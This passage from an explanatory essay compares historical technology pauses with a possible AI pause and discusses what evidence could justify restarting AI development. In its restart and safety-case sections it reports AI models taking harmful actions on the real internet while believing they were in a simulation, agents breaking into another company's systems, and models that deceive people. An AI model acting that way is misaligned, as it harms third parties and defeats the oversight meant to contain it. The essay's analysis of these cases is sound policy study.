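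Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because a failed agreement can be as instructive as one worth copying. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one study in the review, it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that froze one country's lead might fail for the same reason.

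Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, doubts the common story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments took more than a decade after the bombing to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. The failure of the Baruch Plan within a few years of Hiroshima also supports Röhrlich's point. Governments repeatedly disputed where peaceful use of nuclear technology ended and dangerous use began, so the lack of a clear line makes AI less distinctive than critics of the comparison suppose.

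Opponents of an AI pause cite the history of nuclear power as a warning that caution can lead to stagnation. They argue that regulators kept adding requirements until new reactors no longer made economic sense. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply over half the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

The 1979 pause does not explain the stagnation well, because utilities had already stopped ordering reactors. Slow licensing and changing rules probably added to costs. The warning therefore applies better to permanent rules that nobody revises, and to state moratoria like California's, than to a short pause with a list of requirements for ending it.

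Some supporters of stopping AI draw the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that if ordinary regulation and poor economics could hold back an important industry for decades, stopping AI might not require a global police state. But other countries kept building reactors while American construction stalled. That did little harm to American security, whereas governments do fear a rival continuing to work on AI.

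### Can a handful of cases support a general lesson?

The best-documented pauses are few, and most took place in the United States or Europe. Historians know more about the pauses that took effect than about failed calls for one. The studies in Hatz's review have a similar problem, since nuclear weapons emerged only once and nobody can rerun history with different policies. Cases like these are not enough to calculate the probability that an AI pause would succeed.

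Historical cases can still refute a claim that something is impossible, because a single counterexample is enough. The biologists of 1974 showed that scientists sometimes give up promising work before anyone has come to harm. States, too, sometimes choose not to build a powerful weapon that they could build. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

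A sceptic can argue more narrowly that rivals have never jointly paused a technology this profitable, this useful to armies and this hard to monitor. None of the cases here is a counterexample. Most nuclear restraint involved states without nuclear weapons, while the established nuclear powers kept and modernised theirs. But the narrower claim is also weaker, because a lack of precedent does not make such a pause impossible.

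The shortage of non-Western cases matters because a lasting AI pause would need China's participation. China does appear in the record. It was among the first countries to ground the Boeing 737 MAX and among the last to let it fly again, and it imprisoned He Jiankui for editing embryos. Both decisions concerned safety within its own borders, so they are weak evidence of whether it would trust a rival to keep an agreement.

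### What could serve as restart evidence?

Even a pause that held would need a way to end. The MIRI researchers' draft agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the researchers think might take decades. Finding a fault, setting containment levels or testing at low power helped end earlier pauses, and each of these steps has a rough equivalent in AI.

Unlike crash investigators, developers looking for a fault can put the same model back into the same situation. Anthropic did this after one of its models took harmful actions on the real internet while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. The company edited the record of the episode to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the mistaken belief could not fully explain its behaviour.

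This experiment was useful, but it did not identify a defect that could be checked for in every model, the way a mechanic can check every aircraft of a type for the same missing bolt. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's reasons from its weights, and a repair to one model may not work on the next, which comes from a new training run.

A containment level for AI might combine isolation from the internet, limits on what a model can do and constant monitoring. Biologists had a limit on how many weakened bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, but AI developers have no comparable figure for how often a model would escape. The attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail, and containment that works for one model may not hold a more capable one.

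The closest AI equivalents to a low-power reactor test are a limited release and an experiment on a smaller model. Engineers at the Sequoyah nuclear plant understood how the reactor's heat and radioactivity changed with its power, so they could plan a test that limited the damage from an accident. AI developers have no such theory linking a small model's behaviour to a larger one's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, a test small enough to be safe would miss those problems.

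Some researchers say a pause would hold up safety research because they need the newest models to learn how alignment fails. Abiri replies that developers lack understanding rather than access, since they already have full access to models that deceive people and pursue the wrong goals, and still struggle to correct them. Both can be partly right, because researchers could learn a great deal from existing models during a pause but would eventually have to test their methods on a stronger one.

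### Safety cases for models that could do harm

A developer has an easier task if it can show that its model lacks dangerous abilities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of such a claim, that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. If that is true, it matters much less whether the model is well aligned or whether someone steals it.

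A developer can hardly make this claim about a model that can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It has to argue instead that the model will not do harm even though it could. The sample claims for such a system are that restrictions keep it from using its dangerous abilities, that nobody will modify it to remove those restrictions, and that nobody will steal its weights. Harm could result if any one of these claims is false. A developer that is 95% sure of each claim should be only about 86% sure that all three are true, if the claims are independent.

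Anthropic's reports show how difficult the change has been. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk by considering both its models' capabilities and its safeguards. But for automated research, it still argued that its model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion.

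Anthropic's assessments of misalignment risk have also become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic called the risk from a newer model very low but higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones. By August Anthropic had raised its rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company did not plan to release a stronger internal model, but it was not slowing development broadly.

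These ratings would be hard to use as restart criteria. Aviation has numerical standards for some risks, but AI has no such agreed meaning for "low". Outside scrutiny is improving. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks from AI agents used inside the companies. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not supply safety cases for their models that customers could include in their own, for example when a business uses AI to write software for robots that work beside people.

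*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted safety cases from other industries. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced particular hazards throughout its design, and tests check their work. In AI safety cases, developers more often argue that a finished model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. The criticism is fair. AI developers cannot design a model's behaviour part by part, as engineers design an engine, but they can identify hazards before training and change their plans in response. For a pause, this would mean starting the safety case before training the next model.

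A good document is also of little use if the person who approves the model does not understand it. Barrett and colleagues worry about this because decisions are becoming faster and AI can now write a convincing safety case. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, challenge it, predict what would follow from it and revise it when the evidence changes. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.
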